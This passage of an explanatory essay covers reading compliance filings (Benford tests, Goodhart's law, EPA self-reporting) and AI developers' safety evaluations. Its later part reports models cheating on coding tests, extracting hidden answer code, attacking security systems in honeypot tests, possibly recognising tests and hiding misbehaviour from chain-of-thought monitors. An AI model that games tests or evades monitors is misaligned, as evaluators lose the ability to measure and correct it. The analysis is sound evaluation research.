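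Data can pass a Benford's law test even when every figure is too low. If true emissions follow Benford's law and every factory reports exactly half of what it emits, the reported figures follow the law too. Halving a number that begins with 1 gives one that begins with 5, 6, 7, 8 or 9, and halving a number that begins with 2 or 3 gives one that begins with 1. Under Benford's law, 30.1% of numbers begin with 1 and the same share begin with 2 or 3 (17.6% + 12.5%), so the share that begins with 1 stays the same. The other digits also keep their shares, because multiplying every number by the same factor doesn't affect conformity with the law.

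Digit tests can miss honest estimation errors for a similar reason. If formulas put some factories' emissions at double the true amount and others' at half, and these errors are unrelated to how much each factory emits, the reports will still follow Benford's law. A failed test doesn't prove fraud either, since staff who round uncertain estimates to 50 or 500 pounds will produce too many numbers that begin with 5. Digit tests are better at finding invented or heavily rounded figures than at finding understatement. To know whether emissions are falling, readers need something like the air monitors.

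### Goodhart's law

A figure that measures conduct well can stop doing so once people are rewarded for it. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, writing about monetary policy, that statistical relationships tend to break down when governments use them for control. People now apply "Goodhart's law" to any measure that becomes a target. When no reward depends on the figure, a nursing home with many nurses at inspection time probably has many all year. Once star ratings depend on it, homes have a reason to add nurses only for inspections, and the figure becomes a worse guide to staffing during the rest of the year.

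A filer can raise its figure without improving its usual conduct by gaming or misreporting it. Gaming changes the facts that the figure measures, so the report is true but unrepresentative, while misreporting makes the report false. Suppose a nursing home usually provides 3.0 hours of care per resident per day, raises this to 3.6 in the two weeks before an inspection, and reports 3.8 for those weeks. The reported figure is 0.8 hours above the usual level, of which 0.6 comes from gaming and 0.2 from misreporting.

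An auditor who checked the home's records for those two weeks would find only the 0.2 hours. Asking for a full year's figures would make gaming much harder, but the home could still inflate every day's hours. The change to payroll records addressed both problems because it covered the whole year and tied the figures to documents that auditors can check. Neither change would reveal a fall that staff never recorded. Detecting this kind of misreporting by omission requires a separate source, such as hospital claims.

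Changing the measure can also create a new target. In 2018, CMS began giving one star for staffing to any nursing home that reported seven or more days in a quarter without a registered nurse. The HHS Office of Inspector General found that after CMS announced the policy, 27% fewer homes reported any such days, but 7% more reported days with some registered nurse time that was still below the required eight hours. The inspector general saw signs of overall improvement, which is reasonable if the reported hours were real, since residents are better off with a nurse for a few hours than with none. But a home that had a nurse visit for one hour on a day that would otherwise have had none would have kept that day from counting toward the seven while still breaking the eight-hour rule.

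## Routine filings and admissions of violations

Readers can learn nothing from a report even when every sentence in it is true. Suppose a chemical plant must file a safety plan each year and hires a consultant, who writes a good one. The plan describes a safety committee, a training course and a procedure for testing the alarms every month, all of which exist. But the night shift stopped testing the alarms in spring, and nobody in the office knows.

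In 1977, the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan used the term "decoupling" for the separation of an organisation's formal documents and procedures from what it does. They argued that organisations adopt many procedures because outsiders expect to see them. Following every procedure closely could get in the way of the work, so staff carry on as before and managers avoid checking too closely. This doesn't require anyone to lie, because the manager who signs the safety plan may well believe it.

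The sociologist Lauren Edelman found a similar pattern among American employers after the civil rights laws of the 1960s, which banned discrimination but specified little about how to comply. Many employers created equal-opportunity offices, written policies and grievance procedures. These were symbolic compliance, in that they showed attention to the law whether or not hiring and promotion changed. In later work, Edelman and her colleagues found that judges increasingly accepted such structures as evidence that an employer had complied. An employer that can satisfy a court with a written policy has less reason to do more.

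A routine filing mainly shows that the company can file. If safe and unsafe plants are equally likely to have a compliance department that submits a complete plan on time, readers learn nothing about a plant's safety from receiving one.

Voluntary programmes can be even less demanding. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2008) describes WasteWise, an EPA recycling and waste-reduction scheme that companies could join by completing a short online form, with no obligation to spend anything. Members of another EPA programme, Performance Track, received flags, vehicle signs and press-release templates regardless of their later results. Membership did carry some information, because the EPA admitted only companies with good records. But a review the paper cites found that, overall, participants in voluntary environmental programmes improved no more than non-participants.

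### Changes in routine text

If a company copies most of its report from last year's, readers learn little from the copied text but may learn something when it changes. *Lazy Prices* (Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, 2020) tested this on the annual and quarterly reports that American public companies filed from 1995 to 2014. It used four measures of similarity to compare each report with the same company's report for the same period a year earlier.

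One of these, Jaccard similarity, is the number of distinct words that two texts share divided by the total number of distinct words across both. "We expect demand to increase" and "We expect worldwide demand to increase" share five of six words, so they score 0.83. The first sentence shares only two of eight words with "We expect weakness in sales", for a score of 0.25. The measure does not account for meaning, so "We expect demand to increase" and "We expect demand to decrease" score 0.67 even though they make opposite forecasts.

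Each month, Cohen and colleagues sorted companies into fifths by how much their reports had changed. They then calculated the return from buying shares in the fifth that had changed least and betting against the fifth that had changed most, holding each position for three months. After adjustment for standard explanations of share returns, this strategy earned between 0.34% and 0.58% a month. When they compared only the risk factors sections, it earned 1.88% a month, or over 22% a year. Changes also predicted later earnings, profitability and bankruptcies, so they contained information about the companies as well as their share prices.

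Baxter, a maker of medical products, is one of their examples. In its report for 2008, it warned of possible "additional charges" related to its Colleague infusion pumps. In its next report, published in February 2010, the warning became "substantial additional charges, including significant asset impairments". The share price barely moved after this change. In late April, the *New York Times* reported that the Food and Drug Administration was tightening its rules on such pumps, and in early May it reported that Baxter was recalling its own. The shares fell more than 20% in the two weeks around those articles.

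Prices did not react when companies filed their reports, so investors in general seem to have missed these changes. The changes were easy to miss because the average annual report grew about sixfold in length over the period. The delayed effect on prices was weaker when more investors downloaded this year's report together with last year's.

About 86% of the changes were negative in tone. Cohen and colleagues suggest that lawsuits are part of the reason, since shareholders sue mostly over bad news that a company left out. The risk of a lawsuit gives a company a reason to update an outdated paragraph, so the result applies less well to filings that carry no such risk. A plant whose safety plan nobody reads, for example, could leave the old wording in place even after serious problems.

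Suppose 10% of companies have a serious new problem, and 60% of these rewrite their risk section, compared with 15% of the others. A company that rewrites its section then has a 31% chance of having a serious new problem, and a company that leaves it unchanged has a 5% chance.

Even when a company rewrites a section, the reason is often innocent, such as a new lawyer. An average difference of half a percent a month is also small compared with a single share's usual swings, so the method is better for ranking thousands of companies than for judging one. Readers can learn especially little from old warnings. Cohen and colleagues cite a study by Nelson and Pritchard, who found that companies at greater risk of lawsuits revised their cautionary language more, but did not remove it when the risk fell.

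### Why a company would confess

Baxter had to warn its investors, but a company that finds its own violation can often keep quiet about it. It has a reason to report the violation only if it expects to be worse off staying silent.

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, showed how a regulator can obtain confessions without weakening deterrence. Suppose the fine for a violation is $100,000, and the regulator inspects 20% of companies and finds every violation at those it inspects. A violator that stays silent then pays $20,000 on average. If the regulator charges $19,900 to those who confess, every violator that cares only about its average cost will confess. Companies will now break the rule if they gain more than $19,900 from it, instead of $20,000, so the number of violations hardly changes.

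The regulator learns much more, however. The table assumes 1,000 companies, of which 300 break the rule.

| | Without confessions | With confessions |
|---|---|---|
| Violations the regulator learns about | 60 | 300 |
| Inspections | 200 | 140 |
| Fines collected | $6 million | $5.97 million |

The regulator makes 60 fewer inspections because it doesn't need to inspect companies that have confessed. Silence becomes informative too, since all 700 silent companies are innocent. Kaplow and Shavell point out that if inspectors sometimes make mistakes, every company they punish for hiding a violation is innocent, because the guilty have all confessed. The regulator still has to inspect silent companies, even though it expects to find nothing, because companies would have no reason to confess once they learned that it had stopped.

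A much larger discount would weaken deterrence. If confessing cost only $5,000, companies that stood to gain between $5,000 and $20,000 would start breaking the rule and confessing afterwards. The confessions would all be true, but there would be more violations. Some American states have protected companies' environmental audits by keeping the documents out of court or waiving penalties for violations the audits uncover. In a study of industries from 1989 to 2003, Guerrero and Innes found that confidentiality and limited immunity tended to reduce toxic pollution, while sweeping immunity increased it.

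In practice, not all companies that break a rule confess. Kaplow and Shavell suggest that the discount for confessing is often too small, that some companies underestimate the penalty or don't know they have broken a rule, and that others know inspectors are unlikely to catch them. Confessions therefore come disproportionately from companies that expect to be caught, and a silent company may have a violation that is hard to find.

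### Who confessed to the EPA

In 1995, the EPA began offering a bargain of this kind, called the Audit Policy. A company qualifies for the full discount if it finds a violation through systematic self-auditing, reports it within 21 days, corrects it (normally within 60 days), and takes steps to prevent another. The EPA then waives the part of the fine based on the seriousness of the violation, but still charges the part based on what the company gained from it. Nearly 3,500 facilities disclosed violations under the policy between 1997 and 2003.

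*Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) studied how enforcement affected facilities' decisions to report their own violations. According to a summary in an early draft of *Coming Clean* (Toffel and Short, 2007), facilities were more likely to report themselves if regulators had recently inspected them, taken enforcement action against them or singled them out for closer attention. The draft also cites Stretesky and Gabriel, who compared companies that reported their own air-pollution violations with companies that regulators had caught. Companies in heavily inspected industries and regions were more likely to have reported themselves.

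The number of confessions is a poor measure of conduct. Suppose two industries each have 300 violations, and violators pay $100,000 if they are caught or $19,900 if they confess. If inspectors catch 10% of violators in the first industry and 25% in the second, staying silent costs an average of $10,000 in the first and $25,000 in the second. Every violator in the second industry therefore confesses and none in the first does, so the second looks much worse even though both have the same number of violations.

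### Whether confession predicts better conduct

A confession is good evidence of the violation it describes, but a regulator also wants to know what the company will do next. Toffel and Short treated confession as a signal in the legal scholar Eric Posner's sense, a gesture meant to mark the sender as a "good type". Auditing costs money, and a facility with much to hide should be more reluctant to attract the regulator's attention. If so, facilities with good conduct have less to lose by confessing.

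To test this, Toffel and Short compared facilities that had admitted violations with facilities that had not, matching them by industry and by their history of inspections, violations and enforcement over the previous two years. The matched sample had 19,986 facilities, 688 of which had admitted violations. They then counted accidental releases of toxic chemicals, such as those from ruptured tanks. They classed a facility's record as clean if it had no violations or enforcement actions in the year of the match or the two years before.

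| Facilities that confessed | Accidental releases, relative to similar facilities | Inspections, relative to similar facilities |
|---|---|---|
| All | 20% fewer | 17% fewer |
| Clean record | 23% fewer | 23% fewer |
| Poor record | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Admitting violations therefore predicted fewer accidents only at facilities that already had clean records, and inspectors relaxed their scrutiny only of those facilities. The difference between the two groups is less certain than it looks in the table, because it was only marginally significant (p = 0.06). For facilities with poor records, the estimate was 7% fewer releases, which could easily be chance.

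Facilities that admitted violations may already have been planning to improve, so the study can't prove that self-auditing prevented accidents. That matters less to someone who only wants to predict how those facilities will behave. A more serious weakness is that facilities report their own accidental releases to the Toxics Release Inventory, the source of the study's figures. A facility that audits itself properly might find more releases to report, which would hide some of its improvement, while one that wanted to please the EPA might underreport them.

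The later published version of the paper (Toffel and Short, 2011) also found better compliance and environmental performance among companies that confessed. Evidence on self-auditing in general is mixed. In *Firm Decision-making Structure and Compliance with Environmental Regulations*, Evans, Liu and Stafford (2012) cite a study that found better compliance with air-pollution law at facilities whose parent companies had audit programmes. Their own earlier study found that auditing had no significant long-term effect on compliance with hazardous-waste law in Michigan.

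Companies that use the Audit Policy also commit themselves to regular auditing, but they could make that commitment without carrying it out. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) found that facilities were more likely to follow through on commitments to self-regulate if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and if they made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with poor records were significantly less likely to follow through. *Virtue or Else*, a Stanford Social Innovation Review article on this research, credits regulators' monitoring more than their threats.

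A facility under direct threat has a reason to promise whatever will end the threat, so its promise is weaker evidence of what it intends. The threat also makes the facility more likely to confess to past violations. A regulator may therefore learn of more violations by applying pressure, but should put less trust in any promises that accompany the confessions.

### Minor confessions

The EPA presented the number of confessions as a sign of success. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) compared about 3,400 violations that companies had confessed to in 137 Audit Policy cases from 1994 to 1999 with violations that the EPA had pursued through ordinary enforcement.

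| | Audit Policy | Ordinary enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting and record-keeping violations | 91.5% | 17.0% |
| Other violations, including illegal emissions | 8.5% | 83.0% |
| Average fine per violation, before any discount | $5,674 | $17,800 in administrative cases; $527,236 in civil court cases |

The telephone company GTE, for example, had failed to tell the authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid at 229 sites, which the EPA counted as 511 violations. A few large cases like GTE's account for much of the total, but reporting violations still made up more than 70% when Pfaff and Sanchirico counted only the first violation in each case.

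How the discount works may explain much of this. The EPA still charges a company that confesses for what it gained from the violation, so confessing saves money only if the waived share of the fine is greater than the chance of escaping detection. The EPA waived 98% of GTE's fine, or $2.38 million, and GTE paid the remaining $52,264. Confessing was worthwhile if GTE thought it had more than about a 2% chance of being caught. By contrast, a plant that saved $60,000 by not treating its waste water and faces a $100,000 fine would pay $60,000 if it confessed. If it stayed silent and had a 20% chance of being caught, it would expect to pay only $20,000.

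The EPA's policy charges companies that confess for what they gained from the violation. If the EPA estimates that gain correctly, a company that cares only about money confesses when its expected fine is greater than the gain. Such a company wouldn't have committed that violation on purpose, so the policy attracts confessions of oversights. When the gain is greater than the expected fine, the company does better by staying silent, so deliberate, profitable violations stay hidden. Kaplow and Shavell's scheme would instead charge the waste-water plant just under $20,000, which would let it keep most of its gain but make confessing slightly cheaper than staying silent.

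The imbalance has other possible explanations. Pfaff and Sanchirico note that missing paperwork may be cheaper to find than illegal emissions, and that admitting to emissions may be more likely to lead to lawsuits from private citizens. The policy also excludes violations that caused serious harm and those that a company found through legally required monitoring. Many plants probably discover illegal emissions that way, so some of the imbalance comes from the policy's own rules.

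### When a small admission hides a large one

Pfaff and Sanchirico also suggest that some companies might confess to minor violations to distract the EPA from major ones. They call this the "red herring" explanation but had no data to test it. Kaplow and Shavell's model shows when the tactic would work.

Suppose the maximum fine is still $100,000, and the regulator charges $5,000 to companies that confess to a small violation and $20,000 to those that confess to a large one. A company guilty of a large violation could save $15,000 by confessing to a small one instead. If an inspector then found the large violation, the company would have to pay the remaining $95,000. To deter this, the regulator must inspect at least 15,000/95,000, or 15.8%, of the companies that confess to a small violation.

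| What the company reports | Charge | Inspection rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| No violation | $0 | 20% |
| A small violation | $5,000 | 15.8% |
| A large violation | $20,000 | 0% |

A small admission should therefore earn only a little relief from inspection. If the regulator inspected only 5% of the companies that made one, a large violator could expect to pay $9,750 by admitting only a small violation, less than half of what it would pay for admitting the large one. If small admissions carried no fine, they should earn no relief at all. The EPA came close to charging no fine when it waived almost all of GTE's. Inspectors also reduced their visits to facilities that had confessed, though only those with clean records, which may have made small admissions more attractive as a way to distract from large violations.

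Without inspections, the meaning of a minor admission depends on whether plants hiding serious violations make such admissions more or less often than other plants. Suppose 10% of plants are hiding a serious violation, and 20% of the other plants admit to something minor each year. If 30% of the hiding plants make a minor admission to distract the regulator, an admission raises the chance of a hidden violation from 10% to 14%. If only 10% do, because they fear attracting attention, it lowers the chance to 5%. Toffel and Short's results favour the lower figure for facilities with clean records, but only indirectly, because a facility could have fewer accidents while still hiding a violation. The results provide no such reassurance about facilities with poor records.

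### Reading an obligatory filing

The most informative parts of a required filing are usually what has changed since the last one and what the filer would rather have left out. How much a reader can infer from them depends on the filer's record, how hard it looked for problems, and what it would have risked by staying silent.

Suppose a plant reports on its yearly form that it "maintains procedures to prevent leaks", in the same words it has used for five years, and that it had no violations. The statement about procedures is mainly evidence that the plant can fill in the form. The report of no violations is more informative, provided that the plant looked for violations, inspectors still visit plants that report none, and a plant caught lying is penalized much more heavily than one that admits a violation.

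In its rewritten section on storage tanks, Plant B says it checked all 40, found two with overdue inspections and reported both to the regulator, which fined it. Readers can be fairly sure that those two inspections were overdue. The claim to have checked all 40 also limits what Plant B could still be hiding about its tanks, because a large problem with another one would mean that the claim was false or the check incompetent. The admission doesn't limit what it could be hiding about its air emissions. If an inspector had visited a month earlier, Plant B deserves less credit for candour, since it may have expected to be caught. And if it has a poor record, the admission is little reason to expect fewer accidents next year.

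A regulator can design the form to get more reports like Plant B's. It can ask what has changed since last year, how many items the plant checked and how it discovered each violation. It can also print last year's answers beside this year's. Cohen and colleagues found that investors took in changes to a company's text more easily when the text included a comparison with the previous year. A plant could still write "no change" when something had changed, but making a specific false statement is riskier than leaving an old paragraph in place.

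## AI developers' safety evaluations compared with outside evidence

A system card contains far more measurement than a chemical plant's yearly form, but no test directly measures whether a model is safe enough to release. The developer uses test scores to infer what the model can do, then how much harm it could cause, and then whether it is safe enough to release. Any of these inferences can be wrong even if every sentence in the card is true.

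| Inference | A true statement | How the inference can fail |
|---|---|---|
| From score to capability | "The model solved 20% of the hacking tasks." | With better tools and more attempts, it would have solved 70%. |
| From capability to risk | "The model is below our threshold." | The model becomes dangerous before it reaches the threshold. |
| From risk to release | "Our safeguards reduce the risk enough." | Attackers get around the safeguards in a way the developer didn't test. |

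Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, found weaknesses in the first two inferences in reports by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The models are now out of date, but the reports show how the second inference can fail. OpenAI gave its o3 model four biology tests, and it scored close to the maximum on one and matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of helping novices create known biological threats, but it didn't explain why these scores meant that o3 couldn't already do so.

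Anthropic wrote in an earlier card that one biology test could no longer rule out dangerous abilities because models scored too high on it. In its next card, Anthropic reported that its new models scored below the test's threshold, but it did not mention the earlier statement.

Developers can also reword a threshold. According to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* by ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in company documents, Anthropic's CB-2 threshold used to concern help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". It now requires that a model could replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic called the change a clarification. The new wording seems harder to meet, so a model could conceivably cross the old threshold but not the new one. "Does not cross CB-2" therefore means the same thing in two cards only if both used the same definition.

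The third inference depends on what the company does with a result. SecureBio, an organisation that tests AI models for biological risks, points out in its essay *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* that companies often define the scope of outside testing themselves, and that nothing requires them to act on the findings.

### Weak elicitation

Elicitation is the effort testers make to bring out the most a model can do. A model that completes a dangerous task is capable of it, but a failure shows only that the model couldn't do the task with the tools, instructions and attempts it had.

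Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous capability. If the capability exists, a thorough test would find it 95% of the time and a careless test 30% of the time. The chance that the model has the capability falls to about 1% if the thorough test finds nothing, but only to about 15% if the careless test finds nothing. The developer can truthfully write "we found no dangerous capability" in both cases.

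Careless safety testing is cheaper and produces the result the developer wants. A developer has the opposite incentive when it tests a model's usefulness to customers, because a low score loses sales. One way to judge its safety tests is therefore to check whether it gave the model as many tools and attempts as in the tests it advertises.

Stein-Perlman collected three cases in which a different method gave a much higher score.

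| Test | Developer's score | Other score | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's hacking tests | 5% | 100% | Other researchers repeated them with better elicitation |
| Google DeepMind's AI research test | About 0.15 | About 0.72 | DeepMind allowed several attempts |
| Claude Sonnet 3.6 on AI research tasks | 0.21 | 0.51 | METR had tested the model itself |

In the last case, Anthropic's newer model, Sonnet 3.7, scored 0.24 in Anthropic's own tests. The difference between the two testers' scores was thus ten times the difference between the two models' scores. Anthropic had noted that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. Stein-Perlman called the examples cherry-picked, because companies published too little for a systematic comparison. The examples therefore don't establish how common such large underestimates were. A higher score also didn't always mean that a model was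 dangerous. Stein-Perlman thought that Meta's model lacked dangerous hacking abilities, and that Meta had therefore reached a correct conclusion from an invalid test.

The number of attempts strongly affects the results of these tests. A model that succeeds 10% of the time has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. Counting only the best attempt is the cautious choice here because success indicates danger. In the earlier example of a company that published one pass out of four, the same method made a product look safer than it was. Counting the best attempt is most appropriate when users can recognise a success, as a hacker can when an attack works. A novice following instructions for making a pathogen may not be able to tell whether they worked.

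### How METR scored GPT-5.6 Sol

More recent models sometimes cheat on the tests, which creates a new difficulty. In June 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains the method. METR gave the model over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. It used the results to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time.

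METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. On one task, for example, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it also calculated the horizon in two other ways.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
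| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Outside the range METR can measure reliably |

A model's measured success rate can depend heavily on how the tester counts cheating. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves four honestly, cheats on five and fails one. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if the tester leaves out the five tasks, and 90% if cheating counts as success. Counting cheating as failure probably understates the model's ability, since it might have solved some of the five tasks honestly, while counting it as success probably overstates it.

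Transformer noted that 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, while 270 hours is almost seven weeks of full-time work. METR considered none of its figures robust. When it left out Sol's cheating attempts, the upper end of its interval was nearly 900 times the lower end. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model, METR's interval was 75 to 350 minutes, a ratio of less than five.

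METR nevertheless agreed with OpenAI that Sol did not reach the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. METR relied partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and partly on benchmark scores from OpenAI, so its agreement was not fully independent. OpenAI also had the right to review the text. METR reported that it changed no conclusions as a result, but it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight", because OpenAI could have blocked conclusions that depended on confidential information.

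METR doesn't always agree with developers. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined Anthropic's February 2026 argument that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research and development. Anthropic also gave METR non-public material. METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, though the risk could still have been very low. This disagreement makes METR's later agreement with Anthropic about Mythos 5.1 more informative.

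### Tests before and after safeguards

A model can fail to help an attacker because it doesn't know how or because it refuses. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) therefore argues that developers should test models both before and after adding safeguards. At the time, OpenAI had published both kinds of result for its o1 model. Anthropic had tested "low-refusal" versions of Claude without defining the term or reporting results with the safeguards on, and Google had reported results for Gemini 1.5 only with safeguards on.

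Bowen and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI had no access to versions of the models without safeguards, so they estimated the models' knowledge with chemistry questions harmless enough that the models would answer them. They then rewrote the questions as realistic requests for help with a chemical weapon and counted how often each model complied.

| Model | Correct answers to chemistry questions | Compliance with dangerous requests |
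|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Under 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Under 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Under 15% |

The chemistry scores alone don't distinguish GPT-4o from o1, and o1 and Gemini have almost the same compliance rates. Leaving out the chemistry scores would matter if somebody bypassed the safeguards or stole the model, because o1 would then be more useful to an attacker than Gemini. Bowen and colleagues presented this comparison as a demonstration of their method and called their risk thresholds arbitrary.

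OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra, the model it released in September 2026, scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, when it ran with fewer restrictions than ordinary users get. OpenAI also reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of attempts to get around the cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for Sol.

An attacker can try more than once, though. If ten attempts were independent and the model's refusals were the only protection, at least one would succeed 59% of the time against Astra and over 99% of the time against Sol. OpenAI also uses separate classifiers and monitors accounts, so the real risk should be lower, but the 91.5% figure doesn't show how much lower.

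### When a model recognises the test

Volkswagen once sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and switched to a cleaner mode. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) warns that an AI model could do something similar without anyone programming it to. A safety test is evidence of how a model behaves in use only if the model behaves in much the same way when tested.

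They give the example of a coding assistant that has a 50% chance of being misaligned. If it is, it writes code with a deliberate security flaw 1% of the time. The company runs 1,000 tests and releases the assistant only if it passes them all. A misaligned assistant would almost certainly fail at least one, so if the assistant passes all 1,000, the chance that it is misaligned is less than 1 in 20,000.

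That calculation assumes the assistant never recognises a test. Suppose instead that a misaligned assistant recognises some tests and always behaves well in them.

| Share of tests recognised | Chance that an assistant with 1,000 passes is misaligned |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.004% |
| 50% | 0.7% |
| 90% | 27% |
| 99% | 47% |
| 100% | 50% |

In every row, a misaligned assistant would produce about 100 flawed pieces of code in 10,000 uses after release if it never mistook real use for a test. Running more tests helps if the assistant fails to recognise half of them as tests, but not if it recognises them all.

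Tests can still restrain a misaligned assistant that can't tell them from real use. Suppose its strategy is to insert as many flaws as possible, taking into account that a single failed test would prevent its release. With these numbers, it would do best by inserting a flaw about once in 1,000 tasks. It would then have only a 37% chance of passing all the tests, and if released, it would insert about 10 flaws in 10,000 uses instead of 100.

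METR observed Sol reasoning about its evaluation environment, and similar reasoning by Astra could explain one of OpenAI's most favourable results for that model. OpenAI created "honeypot" tests, which gave models a tempting opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving a very hard task. Without production safeguards, Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests and Astra in none. Sol's result is strong evidence that it would attack such systems in some circumstances. Astra's result could mean that it is better aligned, or that it recognised the trap and might still attack such systems in use.

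Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly. In June, METR said it found this somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. METR wrote that it might become more concerned if later models showed far fewer such tendencies, because those models might have learned to evade detection.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra reports that monitors flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. It also reports that Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. Suppose Sol misbehaved 100 times and the monitors caught 80 cases. Forty flags for Astra could mean that it misbehaved 50 times and the monitors caught 80% again, or that it misbehaved 100 times and they caught only 40%.

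Better alignment is still a plausible explanation. Most of OpenAI's evidence that Astra can evade monitors comes from tests in which OpenAI told it to evade them, and the monitors check a model's actions as well as its reasoning. But the number of flags can't establish whether alignment improved without an estimate of how many cases the monitors missed.

### What "Audit Cards" asks for

Readers can rarely tell from a score alone how much a test proves. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) proposed six kinds of context that every evaluation report should include. They also rated 20 reports published between 2023 and early 2025, giving 0 for no information, 1 for minimal and 2 for comprehensive.

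| Item | What the report should explain | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Who | The evaluators' expertise and background | 0.75 |
| What | The purpose and scope of the test, and when its results will be out of date | 1.25 |
| How | The procedure, and how a score relates to the capability in question | 1.15 |
| Access and resources | Which version the evaluators could test, and their time, computing power and funding | 0.35 |
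| Integrity | Who chose the evaluators and who paid them | 0.15 |
| Review | Who checked the work, and how others can ask for corrections | 1.10 |

Staufer and colleagues also ask evaluators to justify their choices, state their assumptions and admit limitations. The reports averaged 1.30 for limitations but only 0.56 for assumptions. One such assumption would be that a model behaves in tests as it does in use. Only three of the 20 reports provided any information on integrity.

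The scores measure how fully a report describes an evaluation, regardless of the evaluation's quality. A developer could get full marks for review by explaining that nobody had reviewed the work and why. Readers could then give the result less weight. METR's report on Sol shows how the missing items can help readers. It lists the versions METR tested, including one without safeguards, and describes OpenAI's right of review. Without that description, readers would have overestimated METR's independence.

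Publishing a model card in the standard format proves little by itself. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Of these, 99.6% had a model card and 75.2% had safety-specific fields. But the safety sections often gave only general warnings, such as that a model may generate harmful content, without describing any test. More popular models were no better documented, so developers of open models don't seem to respond to demand as companies selling to businesses may.

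### Unfavourable disclosures

In 2024, Richard Ren and colleagues found that scores on many safety benchmarks rose along with general capability. They used the word "safetywashing" for presenting capability improvements as safety improvements. A developer can also advertise a model's power by warning that it is dangerous.

On September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI said Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Admitting this had drawbacks for OpenAI, which had delayed parts of Astra's development and release, limited access to the most advanced cyber abilities, and expected the safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work.

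But OpenAI also used the announcement to report the perfect ExploitBench score and two previously unknown vulnerabilities that Astra had found and used during testing. These results might well impress security companies and investors. As in the example of a developer that addresses investors and regulators at once, admitting that a model is powerful may help the developer more than it hurts.

The claim about Astra's abilities is credible anyway, partly because OpenAI was reporting the two vulnerabilities to the software's maintainers, who can check whether the flaws are real. The claim's timing makes it weaker evidence of candour. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI first announced that it could not rule out the Critical level, 17 days after acknowledging that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Astra was not involved in that attack, but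 readers would already have been sceptical of an assurance that OpenAI's next model posed little cyber risk.

The reported decline in monitorability looks more like an admission against the developer's interest than an advertisement, since few customers would pay for a model that is harder to supervise, and the decline also led to public criticism. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts were alarmed by a change in Astra's architecture, mainly because they expected other companies to copy it and take it further until nobody could read a model's reasoning.

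Still, OpenAI didn't disclose the decline in Astra's monitorability at the first opportunity. Gizmodo notes that on the day The Information published a report about Astra, OpenAI wrote only that it would deploy the model with additional monitoring of its chain of thought. OpenAI disclosed the decline two days later, when it released the model. The system card, as quoted by Gizmodo, describes a "substantial decrease" in monitorability, while OpenAI's shorter safety overview says only that monitorability decreased.

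An unfavourable label can also become routine. Anthropic treats Opus 5 as having "CB-1" capabilities, which concern the production of chemical and biological weapons that already exist. It treats Claude Sonnet 5.5 the same way and reports giving it the same protections against misuse. The first CB-1 finding presumably forced Anthropic to build new safeguards. It can apply those safeguards to later models, so the label is less burdensome for them.

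Anthropic has also made an admission that has no promotional value. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a setting meant only for internal use had turned off both the blocking of dangerous biological content in contractors' conversations and the logging of flagged messages, so nobody could find those messages afterwards without searching the raw transcripts. Anthropic added that a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of its suppliers before April 2026.

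Outsiders would have found the lapse very hard to discover, so Anthropic could probably have stayed silent at little risk unless an employee spoke up. That makes the admission much better evidence of candour than the Critical label. Readers can be nearly certain that the lapse happened, but less certain how serious it was. Anthropic searched the conversations with its own Claude Sonnet 5, which flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, 757 of them from Anthropic's own teams. That count excludes any harmful conversations Sonnet 5 missed.

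### Two reports on the Hugging Face incident

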